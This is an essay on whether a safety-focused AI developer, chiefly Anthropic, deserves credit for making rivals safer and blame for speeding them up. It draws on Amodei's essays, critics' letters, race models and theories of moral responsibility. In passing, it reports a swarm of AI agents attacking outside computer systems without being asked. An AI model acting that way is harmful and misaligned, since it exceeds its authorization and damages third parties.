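# Credit and Blame for How Rivals Respond to a Safety-Focused AI Developer

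## What a safety-focused developer claims about its rivals

Several of the companies that build advanced artificial intelligence give safety as a main reason for being in the business. They argue, roughly, that somebody will build the technology anyway, and that a careful company that competes well can lead the others to be more careful too. Critics answer that a strong extra competitor also gives the others a reason to hurry and take risks. The two sides disagree about how much credit and how much blame the careful company deserves for what other companies do in response to it.

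In this report, an entrant is a developer that joins or stays in the competition to build advanced AI and gives safety as a main reason. Most of the argument concerns Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes the claim about rivals more explicitly than anyone else in the industry.

### How one company's conduct reaches the others

A frontier developer is a company that builds some of the most capable AI models. Only a handful exist, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and they compete for the same researchers, customers and investors. Each can try the others' products as soon as they go on sale. So when one shows a new capability or adopts a new safety test, the others find out quickly and have to decide how to respond.

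Anthropic described how its work speeds up the field in an August 2026 assessment of its own risks. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, summarizes the routes Anthropic lists. Other developers train their models on Claude's outputs, a practice called distillation, which Anthropic forbids and tries to block. They also use Claude for their own AI development, which violates Anthropic's terms of service. Anthropic's internal research spreads outside the company. Each demonstration that something is possible and profitable draws more investment. Mowshowitz adds that people push harder when they are behind, and he thinks this is having a large impact on OpenAI in particular.

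Together these make up the acceleration effect, the part of rivals' faster or riskier development that the entrant's presence causes. Only the extra speed or risk counts, because OpenAI would presumably have built powerful models quickly even if nobody had founded Anthropic.

In the same assessment, Anthropic lists the benefits of being a frontier company, including the example it sets, the information it publishes and the laws it has supported. It concludes that the benefits of carrying on outweigh the downsides. Mowshowitz remarks that the company obviously cannot be objective about this, which seems fair. Still, by his account, Anthropic counts the acceleration as a downside of its own activity, even though other people do much of the accelerating.

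### The race to the top

Amodei set out the more hopeful side of Anthropic's claims about its rivals in two essays in the autumn of 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) presents Anthropic as a middle way. He argues that declining to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, and that building it too fast would be reckless. Anthropic would therefore try to show that a company can be careful and still succeed commercially, and would try to get AI companies to compete on safety. He calls this a "race to the top", in contrast to the more familiar "race to the bottom", in which each competitor drops a precaution because the others have.

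Amodei (2026) gave the fuller statement at the end of November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It starts from the premise that the danger from AI is not fixed but depends on how people build the systems: how carefully they train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. If that is right, a company can reduce risk by building carefully, and reduce it a good deal more by getting everyone else to do the same. Amodei claims that Anthropic could lower the overall risk from AI "compared to what it would be if we didn't exist".

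That is a big claim, because it covers models that Anthropic has no hand in building and compares the actual world with a world without Anthropic, which nobody can observe. The claim is that Anthropic exerts an upward pull, meaning that its presence causes part of its rivals' improvement in safety. Amodei describes several channels for this pull, which differ quite a lot in how they work and in how much he says in support of them.

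The simplest is publication. Anthropic's researchers find a better way to shape a model's behaviour or to prevent its misuse, they publish it, and other companies can adopt it. No pressure on the rival is necessary. The published method just makes safety cheaper, since the rival no longer has to invent the technique for itself. (It can also read the paper and do nothing.)

Amodei describes recruitment in the most detail. He writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom joined because of some responsible practice, which he calls X. When a candidate accepts, he asks them to tell the companies they rejected that X was the reason. He reports that after a few candidates do this, the other companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in X. This might work because good researchers are scarce, and a company that keeps losing them for the same stated reason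 learns that lacking X hurts its recruiting.

It is harder to judge how far to trust the account. Amodei is well placed to know what he tells recruits, but somewhat less so to know why another company changed its mind. He names no practice or company in the passage, so outsiders cannot check the claim. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism on the whole but worries about the signal. Candidates who want a job at Anthropic need to fit its culture, so they have a reason to praise whatever Anthropic prizes. The rival may then overestimate how much X matters to recruits. The pull would still work if the rival adopted X because of that false impression. But the worry suggests that the practices most likely to spread this way are the ones that sound good in a job interview, which may not be the ones that reduce risk the most.

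Amodei says much less about customers and the media, only that a similar dynamic "sometimes" arises. Presumably he has in mind a business customer that picks a supplier for its safeguards, or a reporter who asks a company why it lacks something its competitor has. "Sometimes" is much weaker than the "almost without fail" he uses for recruitment, so the strength of the recruitment story doesn't extend to the whole argument.

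The last channel is public risk analysis. Amodei argues that a developer improves society's oversight of AI by sharing detailed accounts of the dangers. This is the longest route, since the analysis has to persuade the public or its officials before it affects a rival. A rival may ignore a published technique or a disappointed recruiter, but it risks penalties if it ignores a practice that legislators have made law. In its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), Anthropic assesses itself under five headings, one of which is that AI safety is "a universal practice backstopped by law". In the foreword, Daniela Amodei, a co-founder, writes that the company directly controls some outcomes and will achieve others only by working with people, organisations and governments. Universal practice must be among the latter, so Anthropic is measuring its own success partly by what its competitors do.

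Amodei compares the process to Adam Smith's invisible hand, in which many separate self-interested decisions can add up to a result nobody directed. He says people underestimate the effects because they are often implicit and decentralised. That may well be true, but it also makes the effects hard to verify, and the same applies to acceleration. When a rival's managers move a launch forward by a month, they are no more likely to record who prompted it than to record who inspired their new safety policy.

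#### What the claim excludes, and what it concedes

Amodei says the aim of the race to the top is to show by example that responsible practices are possible and to use "market-like forces" to bring them about at other companies. He denies that it means rushing to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. A company that justified itself that way would be relying on winning, and could in principle be indifferent to how its rivals behaved. Amodei's reason for Anthropic's existence includes a claim that it will lead rivals to behave better, so he cannot say that Anthropic answers only for its own conduct.

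He then concedes that although the race to the top works better for a leading company, which can pull others upward with more force, "being ahead also accelerates the field". He had made the first point more strongly in October, when he told the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin that the forces behind the race to the top are "hugely more effective" when the company is at the frontier. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints that reply. A footnote to the November essay adds that a company further back can still pull others upward to some extent.

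If this is right, being ahead strengthens both effects, so an entrant cannot increase the pull by moving ahead without also increasing the acceleration. It might instead choose a position a little behind the leader and accept less of each. Whether that would be better depends on how quickly each effect weakens with distance from the front, and the only estimates available are "hugely more effective" and "to some extent".

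Mowshowitz takes the concession to mean that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) so that it can also race to the top, and that this induces others to run both races. He considers Anthropic's "top" woefully inadequate, so he thinks this is a poor trade, particularly since a company in second place can also influence its rivals. Someone who thought today's best practices were nearly good enough would judge the trade quite differently.

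So part of the disagreement is technical. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks of AI "very small". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, doubts this. He thinks getting the risk that low would take many years of slowdown, and probably an international agreement, because the American lead over China is much shorter than that. On his view, a few more careful practices at each company reduce the risk rather little, while each lost month matters a lot. Amodei thinks the practices reduce it a lot. The two could therefore agree about how rivals respond and still disagree about whether the response was worth having.

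Amodei responds to this tension by pointing to Anthropic's record. He writes that the company has tried for six years to navigate between the two effects, with many mistakes, and that at many points it gave up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead to do what its mission required. He believes this record "validates the overall strategy". Such sacrifices are decent evidence that the company means what it says, but weaker evidence about rivals, who may not copy them.

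By the autumn of 2026 he had also concluded that careful building was no longer enough and that the industry had to slow down. His September essay gives two reasons. The first is that AI had begun to do a growing share of the work of building better AI, which is called recursive self-improvement. The second is that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems, including those of the AI platform Hugging Face, without being asked to. He proposed three steps. Anthropic would take the first alone by giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and he called on governments to require the same of other frontier companies. The second, common standards and limits on speed for companies in democratic countries, needs the whole industry and some help from governments. The third needs agreement with authoritarian states.

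Amodei thinks Anthropic can do only one of the three by itself. A company that lets in evaluators loses little if no rival follows, but one that slows down alone may fall behind and, on Amodei's own theory, lose much of its influence over rivals. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, reports that the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, both responded favourably to the proposal. He also points out that Amodei, who made the proposal, runs the company that is currently winning the race.

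### A former employee's case against

In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), former Anthropic employee Shaya Zarkesh considers much the same facts as Amodei's second essay but reaches the opposite conclusion. He published the letter on 26 November, four days before the essay appeared, so it was not originally a reply, though he updated it on 1 December. Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, worked on training Claude to operate computers, and later led a team that built research infrastructure. He left about three months before writing the letter, partly because he no longer felt confident that the world was better off with Anthropic than without it, the comparison on which Amodei rests his case.

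Zarkesh believes that Anthropic's founding premise was sincere and that Amodei cares deeply about the world. He credits the company with setting important precedents for safety and transparency, publishing valuable alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend), working with politicians on regulation, and doing an enormous amount to make people aware of the risks. He writes that it also deserves a great deal of credit for recent sacrifices: embedding external evaluators, delaying the start of its next large training run, and moving a substantial number of researchers from making models more capable to making them safer.

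Against this he sets three ways in which he believes Anthropic has significantly accelerated the race:

- It has pushed the frontier forward itself.
- It has accelerated China through distillation, the copying of abilities from Claude's outputs.
- It has added competitive pressure on OpenAI and Google to focus single-mindedly on recursive self-improvement.

Of the three, only pushing the frontier is Anthropic's own act. The other two require someone else to act, and in the case of distillation, that party acts against Anthropic's wishes.

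He also says that Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all. It then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and over time came to think it desirable to push towards recursive self-improvement. If Zarkesh is right, the company once held and then abandoned the middle position that Amodei's footnote leaves open, which has some of the pull and less of the acceleration.

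The letter contains no estimate of how much faster anyone moved. Zarkesh says he spent the months after leaving in hundreds of conversations, many of them with employees of other developers, but he does not say what those employees told him about why their companies sped up. The acceleration claims are therefore one well-informed person's judgement. Fortune (2026) reported in September that Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at both OpenAI and Anthropic, was resigning from Anthropic and had accused the two of caring more about beating each other and global competitors than about safety. His accusation supports the idea that rivalry drives both companies, but does not show how much of OpenAI's haste is due to Anthropic.

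The letter's most original argument is about how the strategy affects Anthropic's opinion of its competitors. Suppose Anthropic pushes ahead because it does not trust OpenAI to lead. If it came to think better of OpenAI, the downsides of its own speed would remain, but much of the reason for accepting them would be gone. Zarkesh argues that the more charitable Anthropic is towards its rivals, the harder it finds it to justify its own acceleration on safety grounds. He worries that this gives Anthropic an incentive to stay pessimistic, and that the pessimism has hampered cooperation, both among American companies and with China. He thinks the incentive affects individuals too, since people who see themselves as altruists do not enjoy considering that their work may have done harm.

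Having an incentive to believe something doesn't make it false, and OpenAI might deserve all the suspicion it gets. But the race to the top has an awkward consequence that goes a little beyond what Zarkesh spells out. If it makes rivals more careful, Anthropic has less need to stay ahead of them, so the strategy's success weakens the case for continuing it at full speed. Amodei could reply that rivals might relax again without Anthropic's influence, and that his worry about authoritarian states building AI first does not depend on thinking badly of OpenAI. The first reply needs evidence about why rivals behave as they do. The second shifts the argument to China, where Zarkesh thinks Anthropic's views are too hawkish as well.

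A blunter attack came on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which objects that Anthropic warns of recursively self-improving AI "yet races to build it first", and accuses it of trading on a reputation for safety while weakening its safety pledges. The Center's newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), reported that more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November. The signatories include several well-known moral philosophers and, as *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) notes, accelerationists who want AI built as fast as possible, so they can hardly all be objecting to acceleration. Their shared complaint is more about Anthropic's own conduct and ambitions than about its effect on rivals.

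### Credit, blame and the person in between

Amodei and Zarkesh agree that Anthropic has changed how other companies behave, in some respects for the better, and that it has helped to speed up the field. They disagree about how large these effects are. Neither explains how an effect on a rival's behaviour translates into moral credit or blame for the company that prompted it.

Suppose a street has one restaurant, and its owner keeps a dirty kitchen. A second restaurant opens across the street. Its owner posts her hygiene inspections in the window and charges low prices. Diners begin to ask the first owner about his inspections, and he cleans his kitchen. He also has to match her prices, and to afford this, he puts off replacing a failing refrigerator.

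The new owner made a *causal contribution* to both changes, meaning that she helped bring them about. If she had opened somewhere else, the kitchen would have stayed dirty and he would have bought the refrigerator. This describes what happened without judging her. *Credit* and *blame* are favourable and unfavourable moral judgments of an agent for something the agent did or brought about. People can contribute to a bad result without deserving blame for it, and to a good one by luck. So showing that Anthropic sped up OpenAI or improved OpenAI's safety testing would not by itself show that Anthropic deserves blame for the first or credit for the second.

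The old owner is an *intervening agent*, a person or organisation whose free choice stands between someone's act and its later result. The new owner did not scrub his kitchen or tell him to keep the refrigerator. The channels Amodei describes involve many intervening agents, such as the researcher who decides to use a published technique or the manager who hears why a candidate said no. The routes to acceleration also involve many, including investors, people who distil models, and executives unwilling to be second.

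The new owner still deserves credit for keeping her own kitchen clean, even if the man across the road never cleans his. Much of what Zarkesh praises in Anthropic, and much of what the signatories condemn, is likewise the company's own conduct. A developer that claims to lead a race to the top is also claiming some credit for its rivals' safety practices.

Now suppose she tells people that she got him to clean the kitchen, but when somebody asks about the refrigerator, she says that was his decision. That is true, but cleaning the kitchen was his decision too, and she didn't mention that when she took credit for it. She may have a good reason for treating the two differently, or she may simply be taking the credit and avoiding the blame. An entrant that claims the upward pull and disowns the acceleration effect is in the same position. Must an entrant that takes credit for making rivals safer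 also accept blame for making them faster? And can a rival's free choice remove the entrant's responsibility for one of these effects but not the other?

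## The argument that credit and blame stand or fall together

Someone who thinks an entrant can't take the credit and refuse the blame might argue like this:

1. One course of conduct, competing at the frontier, produces both the upward pull and the acceleration effect.
2. Both effects pass through rivals' free choices.
3. A standard that counts or excludes one effect because it passed through a rival's free choice must treat the other effect in the same way.

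Therefore the entrant gets both the credit and the blame, or neither.

The conclusion goes a little further than the premises. Premise 3 rules out one reason for separating the two effects, which is that somebody else made the final decision. There may be other reasons, such as that the entrant wanted one effect and did what it could to prevent the other. "Both or neither" follows only if no such difference matters morally, so an entrant can still claim the credit alone if it can identify a difference that does. But it can't accept credit for OpenAI's safety tests and then deny blame for OpenAI's launch dates on the grounds that OpenAI chose them.

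### A careful newspaper that is also the fastest

Suppose a city has two daily newspapers, both slow and reluctant to admit mistakes. A third opens. Its founder prints every correction on the front page and has hired enough reporters to break most stories first. Readers like the new paper, and the older ones start losing sales. Within a year, both older papers have copied the corrections policy and cut the time they allow for checking a story from a day to two hours. One of these papers then wrongly reports that a local builder has been bribing inspectors. The builder loses two contracts before the correction appears on the next morning's front page.

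The founder contributed to both the false story and the prominent correction. If she had stayed out, the older paper would probably have spent the day checking the story and then dropped it. It would also have put any correction where few readers would notice it.

She might object to premise 1 that she did two separate things. Her corrections policy improved the other papers' corrections and her speed made them hurry, so she could have set the example without hurrying anyone. This objection has some merit, but the other editors copied her policy because she was taking their readers, partly by being first with the news. If a slow monthly had adopted the same policy, it might have gone on for years without anyone copying it. Her speed therefore contributed to both changes, while her policy contributed only to the better corrections.

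Frontier AI looks similar. Amodei thinks commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom. Karpf agrees, but observes that Anthropic has been preparing to sell shares and boasting of a $30 trillion potential market. Anthropic's commercial success is also a large part of why rivals pay attention to its safety practices. Amodei more or less grants this when he writes that a company can pull others upward more strongly when it is leading.

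So premise 1 seems fairly secure for the part of the pull that depends on competing. It doesn't cover a safety technique that a university could have published with the same effect, so Anthropic could claim credit for that kind of work without taking on matching blame under this argument.

### Rivals decide in both cases

Premise 2 is plainly true of the newspapers, because the older editors chose both the new policy and the shorter checks. The case of AI companies is clearer if we look at what a rival would consider when deciding how to respond.

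Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, model two firms that each decide when to stop advancing their technology. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. The level of the more advanced firm sets the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits for good. Suppose a firm has reached technology level x while its rival stands still at level y. The firm gains by continuing as long as

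∂ log π(x, y)/∂x > λ(x)

where π is its profit and λ is the rate at which disaster strikes. The left side is the proportional gain in profit from a little more technology. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a more advanced rival never lowers this gain and may raise it. It follows that two competing firms push the technology at least as far as a monopolist would, and possibly further. (If the rival's level makes no difference to the gain, competition adds nothing and they stop where the monopolist would.)

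In the model, one firm's restraint can also lead its rival to stop. This happens when the firms can see each other clearly and the technology has reached the point where either would stop if it knew the other had. A firm that stops then can count on its rival to notice and stop too. Trust also matters, because if each firm thinks it likely enough that the other will never stop, neither does, and the disaster eventually comes. A company that convinced its rivals of its restraint could therefore make them more willing to stop.

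A firm can therefore lead its rival to go further by advancing, or to hold back by showing restraint. In both cases the rival weighs profit against danger and decides for itself. In the model, each firm advances at a fixed speed until it stops, so the model is relevant to how far rivals go but much less to how fast.

Fudenberg and Koh cite remarks at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 as their motivation. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and Amodei said he would prefer that as well. Both men were describing a choice that depended on what others chose.

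People playing a simplified race behaved in much the same way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development, and their choices depended on what the opponent had done before and on who was ahead. Those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. The study's conclusion refers to "reciprocal Unsafe behaviour", which suggests that players tended to return like for like. If so, a careful opponent who was winning would have pushed them toward safe development by being careful and toward unsafe development by being ahead. Participants in a game have no investors or payroll to worry about, so the result shows that the two influences can coexist but is weak evidence of how strong they are among companies.

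A critic could accept all this and still doubt that the two choices are equally free. A company can adopt a published safety method at its own pace, but one that is losing customers may feel that it has to hurry or close. If pressure makes a choice less free, the entrant would be more responsible for its rivals' haste than for their improvements, which is the opposite of what a defender of Anthropic would want. But pressure also drives some of the improvements, as when a rival adopts a practice because it keeps losing researchers to Anthropic over it.

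### The demand for a single standard

Premise 3 is plausible because it is hard to find anything about free choice that would matter in one case and not the other. The older editor knew what he was doing, had his own reasons and could have refused, both when he adopted the corrections policy and when he cut the checking time. If these facts make him, and not the founder, responsible for the false story, they seem to make him responsible for the corrections as well.

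Not all philosophers accept that praise and blame work in parallel, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* notes that Susan Wolf and Dana Nelkin have questioned whether the two require the same capacities in the person judged. If they don't, the same free choice might affect credit and blame differently, and premise 3 would need a better defence than the editor's state of mind.

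Other objections strike the argument in different places:

- The voluntary intervention principle, on which a later agent's free and informed act relieves the earlier one, fits the argument if it covers good and bad results alike, and the verdict is then "neither". A version that covered only wrongful acts would contradict premise 3.
- A defender who says that the entrant intended the pull and merely foresaw the acceleration can accept all three premises. The objection is to the unstated assumption that nothing else separates the two effects.
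- The same goes for someone who thinks it depends on whether joining the race was right or wrong in the first place.
- Evidence that rivals would have behaved the same way without the entrant counts against premise 1, because then there is no effect to assign.
- If ordinary people give credit and blame differently when someone else acts in between, that puts pressure on premise 3. It wouldn't refute it, since people can be inconsistent.
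- An entrant that measures its benefits against one alternative and its harms against another offends against the single standard itself, and may get the size of both effects wrong.

### The same test can give different amounts

Symmetry of test requires that good and bad effects be included or excluded by the same standard. Symmetry of amount is the stronger requirement that credit and blame be equally large. The argument supports only symmetry of test, because none of its premises concern the size of the credit or blame.

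Suppose that over a year the new corrections policies repair most of the damage from two hundred errors, while the shorter checks add ten errors. The founder could accept responsibility for both and come out well. If the policies repaired ten errors and the shorter checks added two hundred, she would come out rather badly. Either way, a critic can't infer that the founder's blame is large because she claims a lot of credit, or that it is zero because the credit is larger, since the builder has still lost his contracts.

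There are good reasons to expect the amounts of credit and blame to differ in AI. One is that safety improvements and haste may have different numbers of contributors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports arguments by Sara Bernstein and Carolina Sartorio that adding or removing contributors can change how much each one caused a result, and so how responsible each one is. OpenAI has many reasons to hurry, including Google, its investors and its own ambitions, but it may have learned a safety practice from Anthropic alone. That would make Anthropic's share of the improvement larger than its share of the haste, although its lead in the race increases its share of the haste.

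Good and bad influences on rivals also differ in how many companies they must reach before they matter. *Don't rely on a race to the top* grants that competitive pressure brings some improvements in safety, but distinguishes creating pressure to be safer from ensuring that nobody acts unsafely. If one careless developer can cause a catastrophe, persuading four out of five rivals to be careful may leave much of the danger in place, while hurrying the fifth could add a good deal to it. But some dangers come from many smaller failures, such as criminals misusing ordinary models, and there each company that improves helps even if the others don't.

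None of this requires a double standard. Someone can ask the same question about each effect, whether the entrant brought it about through a rival's choice, and find that it did in both cases but to very different degrees.

### Four possible verdicts

An entrant might deserve credit and blame, neither of them, or just one. Thoughtful people could hold any of the four views.

The case for giving the founder both credit and blame rests on prediction and control. She knew the newspaper business well enough to foresee that the other editors would copy what readers liked and hurry to keep up, and she could have stayed out. She was also counting on their reactions, since she wanted to improve the city's newspapers and not just her own. Someone who relies on other people's responses seems poorly placed to call them a surprise. The editor who printed the false story can still be fully to blame for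 it, while the founder is to blame for her smaller part.

The position that a developer deserves neither credit nor blame for its rivals' responses draws support from a broader view of moral responsibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two assassins with the same motives, one of whom misses because a bird deflects the bullet. Some philosophers hold that the two are equally blameworthy, since only luck separates them. Andrew Khoury goes further and argues that people are blameworthy only for the moral quality of their acts of will, never for outcomes. If the same is true of credit, two entrants that took the same care on the same evidence would deserve the same judgment, even if one's rivals copied its safety tests and the other's dismissed them. An entrant could still earn praise for trying or blame for recklessness. But a company that adopts this defence can no longer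 present its rivals' improvements as its own achievement.

The best reason to give the entrant credit but not blame is that it hoped for the good responses and opposed the bad ones. Distillation is the clearest example of a response the entrant opposed, and it would be strange to blame Anthropic for it as if the company had invited the copying. The defence is less convincing where the entrant benefits from what makes rivals hurry. The newspaper's founder may sincerely urge her competitors to check their stories, but she also pays reporters to make sure that anyone who spends a day checking publishes second.

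Ordinary morality often allows blame without matching credit, though this sounds harsh. The same encyclopedia article observes that minor wrongs can earn blame, while minimally decent behaviour seems too little for praise. If testing a dangerous product properly is the least that any developer owes, an entrant that gets a rival to do it may have helped to produce only minimal decency. Adding to the danger, however, wrongs people who never agreed to bear it.

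Someone making this argument might also draw on Christopher Kutz, who uses the example of the Allied bombing of Dresden in the Second World War. According to the encyclopedia, the raid involved far more aircraft than it needed, so each pilot could say that his bombs made no difference. Kutz holds the pilots accountable because they took part with overlapping intentions, regardless of what each one's bombs added. A developer that says the race would go on without it is in a somewhat similar position. But the pilots were cooperating on a mission, while AI companies are trying to beat each other, so it isn't obvious that the companies share the kind of intention Kutz has in mind. Kutz also blames people for taking part, which is different from blaming a developer for speeding up its rivals by entering the race.

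The blame-only view has to treat everything rivals adopt as the bare minimum. But some of the practices Anthropic hopes to spread, such as giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, go well beyond what companies in most industries do.

### Deciding beforehand and judging afterwards

Someone can cite the likely effects of a decision to justify it beforehand, and other people can ask afterwards who is responsible for what happened. The argument about credit and blame is mostly about responsibility.

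In a published debate with Dancy, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon draws a related distinction between using a moral principle prospectively, to guide action, and using it retrospectively, to appraise how a person decided. Lillehammer (2010), in *Scanlon on Intention and Permissibility*, explains a later version with the example of a promise. If someone breaks a promise, the act is normally wrong because they made the promise. If they broke it out of selfishness, that is a further criticism of how they decided. Lillehammer doubts that an act's wrongness can always be separated so neatly from the reason behind it, since an act done purely to humiliate someone seems wrong because of that reason. Even so, the distinction helps here, because deciding who is to blame doesn't automatically settle what to do.

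Suppose the newspaper's founder asks a charitable foundation for money before she opens, arguing that the new paper will make the other two more honest. A trustee asks whether it will also make them sloppier. The founder can't reply that this would be the other editors' own doing, because becoming more honest would be their own doing too. If she can predict the welcome reactions well enough to cite them in her application, the trustee can consider the unwelcome ones. A free choice can be quite predictable, and the builder loses the same two contracts no matter who decided to skip the check.

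The founder could honestly reply that the haste will be slight, a claim the trustee can examine. She could also withdraw the claim about her competitors and ask for money on the ground that the city deserves one good paper. An AI company could likewise justify itself by the usefulness and safety of its own products. Anthropic's case is more ambitious, since Amodei also counts on making other companies' models safer. If Anthropic counts those improvements as part of its reason for entering, it must also count the extra danger at other companies.

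A moral theory could give the harm less weight because it comes through other people, but it would then have to discount benefits that come through other people too, or explain why not. Many people instead give more weight to contributing to a harm than to contributing to an equal benefit, which would make entry harder to justify.

Counting the harm doesn't by itself show that a developer should stay out. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they work toward artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do roughly whatever people can. In the model, when a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, the firms together put more into speed, and the risk of catastrophe if they succeed goes up. But the entry of a cautious public developer can make society better off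 in some environments. Anthropic fits neither case very well, because it has brought a great deal of new money into the field and is a private company with investors to satisfy.

When the builder later loses his contracts, he complains to the founder, and she tells him that the other editor had a duty to check and chose not to. That may be a good answer. She can be blameless for this mistake even if she was obliged to consider such mistakes beforehand. She may also have been right to open the paper, because it did the city far more good than harm, and still owe the builder something.

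### Carlsmith's weighing

Joe Carlsmith's *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) gives an example of counting both effects when making a decision. Carlsmith, a philosopher, wrote the essay in November, after almost seven years at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, when he was about to join Anthropic to help design Claude's character.

He weighs Anthropic's benefits against its "marginal role in exacerbating race dynamics, accelerating timelines" and contributing to risky development. The benefits are things that a frontier developer is unusually well placed to do and that Anthropic is unusually likely to do, such as setting good norms for the industry, sharing safety research on the most capable models, showing the public when models behave alarmingly, and arguing for the right regulations or pauses. He thinks the benefits outweigh the harms, so Anthropic is probably good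 for the world. He feels worse when he imagines the AI industry without Anthropic than with it.

He writes that he is "less sure than I'd like to be" about this. He warns that anyone imagining a world without Anthropic should also imagine what its staff would be doing, since many might be working on safety elsewhere. He is also wary of any story in which Anthropic does the good things at a crippling cost to its business. He doesn't think his own choice depends on the answer, because he could do good at a company that did harm on balance.

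Carlsmith gives no estimate of either effect, and a feeling about two imagined industries is weak evidence on so large a question. One reader commented that the essay reads like a full justification for not taking the job. But that reader was disputing how much weight each effect should get, and nobody in the exchange suggested leaving the acceleration out. The weights have probably changed since then. Anthropic has moved to the front of the race, which on Amodei's account strengthens both the pull and the acceleration, and there is no reason to assume it has strengthened them equally.

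Carlsmith is much more confident about a narrower point, that the medical and economic benefits of superintelligence do not currently justify the risk of building it, for Anthropic or anyone else. The only viable justification he sees is that someone else may build it anyway, and he adds that even this can be a bad reason if the person really wants to be part of the action. He thinks a wiser and better coordinated world would not allow any company to try, but he doesn't conclude that Anthropic should shut down unilaterally in this one.

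If he is right, a developer's whole case for building superintelligence depends on a prediction about what other companies will freely choose to do. The developer can hardly rely on that prediction without considering how its own presence changes their choices. It also has to ask how soon the others would build superintelligence without it. If they are hurrying partly because of the developer, then it helped create part of the threat it cites as its reason for building.

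Carlsmith thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race alone and turn to advocacy or to safety research it gives away. A company that justifies itself by its effects on rivals has to keep that possibility open, because it decides again with every new model whether to stay. If the acceleration came to outweigh the good the company was doing, its reason for staying would be gone, even if its rivals deserved all the blame.

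## Whether a rival's free choice cuts off responsibility

An entrant that wants to deny responsibility for its rivals' haste can appeal to an old legal idea. When one person creates the conditions for a harm and another knowingly and freely causes it, English and American courts often hold only the second person responsible. On this view, the later choice *screens off* the earlier act, meaning that it removes or reduces the first person's responsibility for the result. If OpenAI's choices screen off Anthropic's part in OpenAI's haste, then much of Zarkesh's letter to Anthropic should have been addressed to OpenAI.

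### The voluntary intervention principle

The best-known version comes from *Causation in the Law*, by the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. They wanted to explain how people pick out a cause from the many things an event depended on. A stabbing in a restaurant might not have happened if the waiter hadn't laid a knife on the table, but nobody would say the waiter caused it. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 12 Hart and Honoré, selections from Causation in the Law*, notes for a philosophy course, their answer is that people trace the consequences of an act forward until they reach a coincidence or somebody's voluntary act, and don't attribute what happens after that to the original act.

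Hart and Honoré gave a narrower rule for criminal cases, called the voluntary intervention principle, which Bazargan-Forward (2016) quotes in *Accountability and Intervening Agency*. Under this rule, the law normally relieves the earlier person of criminal responsibility if the later person's act is "free, deliberate and informed", the two are not acting in concert, and the later person either intends the harm or recklessly courts it.

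Hart and Honoré define a free act fairly strictly. An act isn't free if the person had lost control of their muscles, didn't know what they were doing, acted under duress, had no fair choice, or was trying to escape a predicament that the person who acted first had created. A company that brings forward a launch to keep up with Claude easily passes most of these tests, since its managers know what they are doing and can say no. If losing customers to Anthropic counted as a predicament, hardly any business decision would be free, including a decision to adopt a safety practice.

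Courts have had trouble applying the formula. Du Bois-Pedain's *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021) discusses the English case *Kennedy (No 2)*, in which the judges decided that a drug user who injected himself had made a voluntary and informed choice, so the defendant hadn't caused his death. Du Bois-Pedain finds it strange to treat an addict craving a fix as a prime example of a free agent. In another case, a police officer shot at a suspect who was using a hostage as a shield and killed the hostage. The shot counted as voluntary enough for a civil negligence claim, but not as free enough to relieve the suspect of responsibility.

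Honoré reports a related objection in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*. Critics say his criteria are too vague to settle hard cases, so a court applying them is really deciding who should be liable. If the critics are right, an entrant can't use the principle to prove that it isn't responsible, because it would have to establish that on other grounds before anyone could say whether the principle applied.

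### Giving rivals reasons and opportunities

The principle has two exceptions, which matter here because rivals respond to Anthropic in several ways. The first covers people who give someone else a good reason to act, by bribing, advising or persuading them. Even if the act is fully voluntary, the persuader has induced it and remains connected to the result. The second covers people who provide an opportunity for harm that they know others commonly exploit. Somebody who leaves a car unlocked in an area full of thieves can't say the theft had nothing to do with them.

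A defender of Anthropic could rely on the exception for giving someone a reason to act. Amodei has new recruits explain their choice to the companies they rejected, which deliberately gives those companies a reason to adopt Anthropic's practices. If they do, Anthropic can say that it induced the change. Since nobody at Anthropic advises OpenAI to hurry, the principle and its exceptions might let Anthropic keep the credit when rivals adopt its practices and avoid the blame when they speed up.

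That works for the recruitment story, at least as Amodei tells it. It works less well where Anthropic's pull on rivals depends on its commercial success. If that success counts as giving rivals a reason to copy a safeguard, it also gives them a reason to hurry.

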